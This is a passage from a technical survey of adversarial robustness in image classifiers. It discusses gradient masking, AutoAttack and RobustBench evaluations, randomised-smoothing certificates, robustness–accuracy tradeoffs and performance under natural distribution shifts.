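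The raters saw only images on which the network's prediction had changed. If the attack altered the true class of one of the other 7,371 images, the network's unchanged prediction was wrong, but the benchmark counted it as correct.

### Models that ignore real changes

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied this opposite failure, in which the true class changes but the model's output does not. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible ImageNet classifier, whose final layer holds all the information in the image. One part of that layer gives the scores for the 1,000 classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored part from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores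 as the first.

An image contains far more than 1,000 numbers, so many images must share the same scores. Surprisingly, the scores constrain the visible content very little, even in a network about as accurate as other classifiers of the time. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in a standard, non-invertible network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the effect to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence.

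Their changes had no size limit, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same failure inside the ball in which a model is supposed to be robust. They used MNIST, the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, with ε up to 0.4. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to fade a stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. An automated method took each of 100 test digits, found the most similar training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

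At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues gave these digits to a network mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the automated digits their original label 96% of the time and agreed with the raters 63% of the time. It agreed with the raters on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the digits keep their original labels, and many of those labels were no longer right after the changes.

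Adversarial training made networks less likely to agree with people about digits whose labels had changed under perturbation. On digits that people relabelled after perturbations at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did. Among adversarially trained networks, those trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often.

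Choosing a different limit on the size of the change would not solve this. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. If a model keeps its answer for every change up to some ε larger than ε*(x), it must misclassify some input within that range. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the model may still change its answer under larger changes that leave the true class the same. In one of the paper's examples, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

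A better measure of distance could in principle separate the two cases by always placing inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every input perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test data because some features predict the label in the dataset but have little to do with its meaning. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the dataset never includes a faint 5 drawn over a fading 3, and a model loses no clean accuracy by calling such an image a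 3. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

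## How close do measured figures come to the true worst case, and can models be compared?

Published figures for adversarial accuracy are only bounds on the true value, because finding a network's worst perturbations exactly is NP-hard. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on an image, but after a failed attack, a different perturbation might still fool it. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. A certificate proves that the model answers correctly under every permitted perturbation of an image. The share of images with certificates is a lower bound, because the model may also be safe on images for which nobody can prove it.

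Suppose a tester runs two attacks and one certification method on ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Attack B | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
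| Certificate | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each attack alone gives an adversarial accuracy of 60%. Only five images survive both, so together the attacks give 50%. The certificates give 30%. The true figure for these ten images is 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on images 6 and 7.

The search error is the difference between the figure measured under attack and the true worst-case figure. It always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test images doesn't reduce it.

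The certified lower bound and the attack-based upper bound on worst-case accuracy nearly meet for some networks trained to be easy to certify. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and got an upper bound of 93.96%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a CIFAR-10 network with bounds of 32.24% and 32.64% at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks not trained for certification, certified accuracy is often far below true worst-case accuracy, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report only upper bounds in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard.

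### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards harmful perturbations, can mislead a tester's attack as well as one-step training. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by the same large number can cause it. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers and its true adversarial accuracy don't change. But the gradient of cross-entropy is

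∇_x L = (p_y − 1) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

where z_i is the score for label i and p_i is the probability computed from the scores. If the true label's score is 20 above all the others, each wrong label has a probability of at most about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the scores by 10 lowers this to e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Then p_y is 1, every term in the gradient is zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found almost entirely zero gradients in a published CIFAR-10 network, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

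Masked gradients misled many early evaluations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these included steps without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Without added adversarial training, none of the six kept more than 9% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47%.

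Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Some images survive even when the perturbation has no size limit.
- Raising ε does not help the attacker.

Each of these signs suggests that an attack is failing, but an attack may also fail without showing any of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test.

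By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of thirteen recent defences, in most cases to that of a baseline network. The original testers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that could rise without causing an error. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described the same cycle of proposed and broken defences, and found no defence that combined scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

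### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein nevertheless wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning it to the defence. Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point so far.
- **Auto-PGD with a scale-free loss** works the same way but makes a separate run towards each of nine wrong labels.
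- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again towards nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It sees only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 5 and the next two labels score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so this trick no longer hides the gradient. The loss is positive only when the answer is wrong, which also meets Robey and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy.

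AutoAttack counts a network as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. The table shows the remaining accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from papers by Mądry et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. The perturbation limit was 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
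| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have judged Pang's network by far the most robust of the four, although its adversarial accuracy is zero. FAB failed completely on Xiao's network, which uses an activation function designed to mask gradients.

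Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation ran PGD with 180 restarts and got a result 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

AutoAttack can still miss errors. On Xiao's network, Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the warning signs. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

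### The best CIFAR-10 figure

RobustBench accepts only networks that suit such a standard test. Their gradients must generally not be zero, and they must always give the same output for the same input and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Entrants must also have a public paper and normally have to share the network so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate "best known" column and ranks the network by it.

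Ranking by this column changes which network comes first. The survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) names a network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% adversarial accuracy as the most robust on CIFAR-10. (Captions in the survey give a maximum of 64%, which contradicts its text and tables.) On the RobustBench leaderboard of April 2026, 75.28% is only this network's AutoAttack score. Its best known figure is 73.10%, which puts it second to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the Bartoldson network first in June. Even for that network, some of the counted errors are on attacked images that no longer clearly show the labelled object.

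The network in second place is actually Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one addition, MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features. Removing them makes the function flat in places, so its gradient there is zero and an ordinary attack loses information. Testers got the lower figure by substituting a usable gradient for the missing one. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the same pattern for two other networks:

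| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, a 2023 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seems to help under AutoAttack but does slight to moderate harm under the stronger attack.

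### Comparing models

These reversals can happen because the attacker searches each model's perturbation set separately and may search one less successfully than another:

measured gap between models = true gap + difference in search error

With MeanSparse, AutoAttack overestimated the top network's robust accuracy by at least 2.18 points, more than the apparent gain of 1.57 points. We can be sure that one model is more robust than another on the test images only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. The leading CIFAR-10 networks have no certificates tight enough for this comparison, so their ranking is provisional.

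Testing every model on one fixed set of perturbed images does not solve the problem, as the scores of classifiers A, B and C showed.

Transferring attacks from several models makes the comparison less dependent on any one of them, but the scores still depend on how closely each target resembles the source models. Croce and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones and strongly in the other combinations. A tester who used only robust sources could therefore make ordinary networks look safe. Transferred attacks are more useful when added to direct attacks. One network on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when testers added perturbations made against the network it was built from.

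Attacking each model separately estimates the right quantity, that model's own worst case, but using the same settings for every attack doesn't make the search errors equal, as the results for the four networks show. Testers need to adapt the attack to each model and report how hard they searched. Failure rates of language models under adversarial testing also depend on how hard testers search.

Even with no search error, comparing models at one ε can mislead if their accuracy curves cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the whole curve with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Further search can only reduce d(x), the size of the smallest such perturbation found for image x, so it can only lower the estimated curve.

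They combined several such attacks, using 17 networks to decide how much of the search to give each attack, and tested the result on 13 other networks. At the usual ε for the ℓ2 norm, their largest combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13. For the ℓ∞ norm, it was at least as strong on only five, and AutoAttack's figures were on average 0.2 points lower. So AutoAttack is hard to beat in the setting most researchers use, at least for an attack that isn't adapted to the particular network.

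Changing ε changed the ranking of the networks considerably. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places over the range of ε tested. Some of this movement may be chance, since each score came from only 1,000 images.

The choice of norm can matter even more. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks, using the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) as well as ℓ∞:

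| Trained against | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ1 limit 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ1 perturbations | 35.7% | 51.7% |

Scionis and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number, the area under it divided by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the largest d(x) achieved by any network in the comparison. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the number doesn't show whether a network is strong against small perturbations or large ones, and adding a network to the comparison can change it. They acknowledge that a network with masked gradients can still look more robust than it is, because all their attacks use gradients.

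They suggest saving effort by rejecting a new network if an attack that needs little computation already puts its curve below that of an established network under a more computationally demanding attack. Further attacks can only lower the new network's curve, but a better attack could also lower the established network's curve, so whether the rejection is sound depends on how thoroughly people have tested the established network.

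### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids search error because it covers every permitted perturbation, including those no attack has tried. Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for large networks by changing how they classify. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

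Suppose the network gives the correct label on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above ½. An adversary who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the noise. For a given p, this does the most harm when the network's decision boundary is flat and δ points straight at it. The share of correct answers is therefore still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above ½, and the smoothed classifier's answer stays correct, as long as

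‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, no change shorter than 0.58 can make the smoothed classifier wrong. This is the same formula that converted a model's error rate in noise into a distance to the nearest error, but here it guarantees a minimum distance for the smoothed classifier, though not for the original network.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, which limits the length that can be certified. If the network is right on all of 100,000 copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a length of 3.81σ. The usual ℓ∞ set for CIFAR-10 includes changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, so certifying the whole set this way would require a σ of at least 0.46. That is almost half the range from black to white, and noise that strong makes the images much harder to classify.

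### Certificates for a shifted distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses noise to guarantee a model's average accuracy instead of its answer on each image. The model classifies only one noisy copy of each input. The guarantee covers every distribution within 1-Wasserstein distance ε of D, with labels unchanged.

The proof starts with two images a distance d apart. The Gaussian distributions of their noisy copies differ in

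ψ(d) = 2Φ( d/(2σ) ) − 1

of their probability, so the model's chance of being right can differ by at most ψ(d) between the two images. A transport plan pairs natural images with shifted ones that are on average at most ε away. Because the curve ψ bends downwards, the average of ψ(d) over these pairs is at most ψ(ε). Therefore

accuracy on the shifted data ≥ accuracy on D − ψ(ε)

where both accuracies include the effect of the noise. With σ = 0.25, a model that scores 80% on D is certain to score at least 64.1% after any shift of 0.1. For a shift of 0.5 the guarantee is only 11.7%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

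Kumar and colleagues also measure the distance by the change in an image's colour balance, or in its brightness and saturation, and randomise those settings instead of the pixel values. This allows useful guarantees for changes that would be very large in the ℓ2 norm. For hue rotations, they use noise whose distribution stays the same under any rotation, so the certified accuracy doesn't fall however far the hue is rotated.

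Computing a certificate for the whole distribution from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, roughly as much computation as earlier smoothing methods need for a single image. A tester can estimate accuracy on D from ordinary test data, but needs separate evidence that the new data lie within ε of D.

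## How do models trained for the worst case perform on natural data and natural shifts?

In the example with two Gaussian clouds, classifier C had both the highest clean accuracy and the highest adversarial accuracy, so a defender could train for the worst case without losing clean accuracy. On real images, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. For example, it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about 8 points.

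### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some distributions no model can have both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

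With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Since x₁ matches the label only 95% of the time, a model trained for clean accuracy will rely mainly on the weak features.

An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sum then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same adversary cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ still has 95% accuracy.

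No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its adversarial accuracy for ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from examples that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose an example has label +1 and x₁ = +1, and the adversary reverses its weak features. The result looks exactly like a natural example with label −1 and the wrong x₁. If the model predicts −1, it classifies the natural example correctly but the attacked one incorrectly. Examples with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as examples with a wrong one, so each point of clean accuracy gained by relying on the weak features can lower adversarial accuracy by 19 points.

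Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, where the perturbed images acted as useful extra examples. As they added data, the gain shrank, and then adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

The classes in this example overlap, so the same input can come from either one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are well separated, so the conflict is not inevitable. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or about 54/255. Two perturbations of 8/255, one to each image, can close a gap of at most 16/255. The classes in MNIST were also far enough apart, as were those in SVHN and a simplified ImageNet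 after the researchers removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

They then proved that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change smaller than r. For each input, this classifier finds the closest input that any class can produce and assigns that class's label. It works because a change smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

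However, the theorem covers everything the classes can produce, while the measurements cover only samples. Data from the example of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test, even though the conflict there is provable. With 10,000 weak features, two examples nearly always differ greatly in at least one. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair with different labels would still be more than 4 apart, about 70 times ε. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between samples and distributions, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appears in the test set. The example shows that a conflict can exist even when no such pairs appear.

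Their experiments suggest another reason for the loss in clean accuracy. The training methods that gave the most robust networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy, on natural images as well as attacked ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods and raised both clean and adversarial accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that robust classifiers that generalise are difficult to learn, and stresses the amount of training data. If so, at least part of the loss comes from poor generalisation, which more data or better methods could improve.

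### The measured cost

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. The last column of the table includes only the adversarially trained models for which the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was available.

| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
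|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |

Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only an approximate one. For example, many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, where the numbers give the network's depth and width. Bunzel compares them with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. A larger ordinary network would probably score higher, so this match may understate the accuracy lost to robust training. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches lowers the average accuracy loss by 3.5 points, but it leaves out 28 of the 38 robust models, so we can't tell how much of the change comes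 from better matching.

Robust and ordinary models of the same design can differ in more than whether they were trained against an attack. The ordinary accuracies come from standard published training runs, while many of the robust models also learned from extra real or generated images. With this extra data, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit average 93.65% clean accuracy, about two points below typical ordinary networks of these designs. The best ordinary model of any design scores 99.5%.

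### Shifts that nobody designed

A model that loses some accuracy on D might still be worth using if it performed better when the data changed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including new photographs, video frames, artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks.

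A higher score on shifted data does not by itself show robustness, because models that do better on the original test set usually do better on the new one too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend β to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original data. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on original data)

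Suppose a model scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, while ordinary models that score 80% on the original data usually get 68% after the shift. The model's effective robustness is the difference between 75% and 68%, or 7 points. A method can produce a model with positive effective robustness but lower accuracy on both datasets, which can make the model a poor choice. Relative robustness accounts for this by measuring the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method.

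On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, resistance to adversarial attacks told them almost nothing about effective robustness. The correlation was −0.05. Adversarially trained models did have an advantage on some other data:

| Shifted data | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (neighbouring video frames) | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
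| YTBB-Robust (neighbouring video frames) | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

The video figures are averages over several models (ResNet-50 networks for relative robustness), while the last row is for the single adversarially trained network with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Models trained on extra data did better still on that dataset, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. In the video tests, the score for each scene depends on the worst prediction among about 20 neighbouring frames. The images are natural, but which one counts depends on the model, much as an adversary's choice within S does, so it makes sense that adversarial training helps here. But the ordinary ResNet-50 networks classified the worst frames more accurately on average, because they started from a higher accuracy.

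Another dataset of natural photographs, ImageNet-A, contains only images that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Like the data induced by classifier A, it is therefore a fixed test set chosen to fool a model other than the one being tested. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so the images were unusually hard mainly for models like the one used to select them.

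Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped broadly across natural shifts, but its gains were inconsistent and, outside ImageNet-R, mostly small.

### Noise, fog and contrast

Adversarial training helps with noisy images, as the relation between errors in noise and distance to the nearest error suggests it should. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels for some of these corruptions. The last column is for a network trained on images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1.

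| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on particular types of image corruption, even when the overall average doesn't show it. At the most severe level of contrast reduction, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training. In the most severe fog, it was 76.6% and 44.2% respectively. These changes are far outside the usual perturbation set. Halving an image's contrast moves a colour value that is 100 levels from the average by 50 levels, whereas the adversary in training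 may move it by only 8. Adversarial accuracy therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy on foggy images, although people can read them easily.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain the pattern of gains and losses by splitting each image into frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. The energy of random noise is spread evenly across frequencies, so noise has a larger share of fine detail than a natural image does, whereas fog and lower contrast mainly alter the gradual changes.

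Networks can learn a lot from fine detail. An ImageNet network given only the high frequencies of images, which looked almost blank to people, reached over 50% accuracy. Yin and colleagues think these patterns are related to the non-robust features that let networks learn from perturbed and mislabelled images. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes, so it becomes more robust to noise but less robust to fog. When Yin and colleagues added disturbances of equal size confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

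Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that had the same frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency disturbances, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### Adversarial accuracy after a shift

So far the shifted images have mostly had no adversary. In use, a model may face both at once, with an attacker altering images that already differ from the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *OODRobustBench*, using 706 models trained to be robust. They attacked images from new datasets and images with corruptions, within the limit used in training. Separately, they attacked the original test images with larger perturbations, a different norm, and changes that no norm limits, such as recolouring and small distortions of shape. The table gives the average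 number of points of adversarial accuracy lost:

| Training setting | New images, familiar attack | Original images, new attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The averages combine changes in the images with changes in the attack. This matters most in the ℓ2 setting, where the 31-point average comes largely from attacks that the models never saw in training.

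For most of the new datasets and corruptions, adversarial accuracy after the shift was close to a linear function of adversarial accuracy on the original test set. The slope was usually below one, so the most robust models lost the most. For instance, the leading CIFAR-10 network in the comparison fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on new images. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain on the original data brought a gain of only about one point after the shift.

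Li and colleagues extend the trend lines to a model with 100% adversarial accuracy on the original test set and predict that current methods cannot exceed about 66% on new images for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, or 43% for ImageNet. These ceilings assume that the trends continue far beyond the best existing models, and some models already depart from the trends. One method ranked 22nd on the original data but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell to 57th overall. The trends were also weaker for fog and contrast, and resistance to norm-limited attacks poorly predicted resistance to shape distortions.

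Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not predict adversarial accuracy after a shift. One ResNet-18 trained with PLAT, a method designed for common corruptions, scored 80.3% on unattacked shifted images, but its adversarial accuracy was 0.1% even on the original test set. Another ResNet-18, trained with PGD, had 49.4% adversarial accuracy on the original test set but scored only 64.6% on unattacked shifted images. The choice between them depends on whether a buyer is more concerned about changes in weather and cameras or about attackers.

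### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make models depend more on spurious features. A spurious feature, such as the water in the background of most pictures of water birds, predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection with it.

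Adversarial training can favour classifiers that rely on spurious features. Suppose a core feature x₁ always equals the label y, and a spurious feature x₂ also equals y throughout the training data. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature. Its margin is 1, and an ℓ2 attack needs size 1 to reduce the margin to zero. With weights (½, ½) the margin is still 1, but the Euclidean length of the weights is only 0.71, so the attack needs size 1.41. Adversarial training therefore favours using both features, because the adversary then has to split its perturbation between them. If the correlation later breaks and x₂ = −y, the classifier that uses both features has a margin of zero and can only guess.

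An ℓ∞ adversary can move both features the full distance at once, so splitting weight between them brings no benefit. But if the spurious feature is larger, say x₂ = 3y, the classifier can use x₂ alone and withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 3. It then gets every example wrong when the correlation reverses. In linear regression, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features, whereas training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only when those features were larger in scale than the core ones.

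They looked for the effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. One test measures how much accuracy drops when objects are pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. The drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. A ResNet-50 trained against the largest ℓ2 perturbations lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. The evidence is therefore much stronger for ℓ2 training than for ℓ∞ training.

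On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, the networks also did worse than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. They showed no such shortfall on common corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact. But ObjectNet changes viewpoints and rotations as well as backgrounds, so the results don't isolate the cause.

A spurious feature can raise measured adversarial accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that was correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A model can therefore score well on an adversarial test that uses draws from D by relying on a pattern that will fail elsewhere.

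Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied when perturbations have the opposite effect, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. In their model, a core feature has mean μ₁y. A spurious feature has mean μ₂y with probability ζ and −μ₂y otherwise, so on average it points towards the label by (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An ℓ∞ attack reduces both averages by ε, which removes a larger share of the smaller one. A rough calculation with ε = 0.2 shows how this can help or harm:

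| Means and ζ | Core average | Spurious average | Spurious average divided by core average |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.6 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1, ζ = 0.95 | 2 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.45 → 0.39 |
| μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.95 | 1 → 0.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 1.80 → 2.00 |

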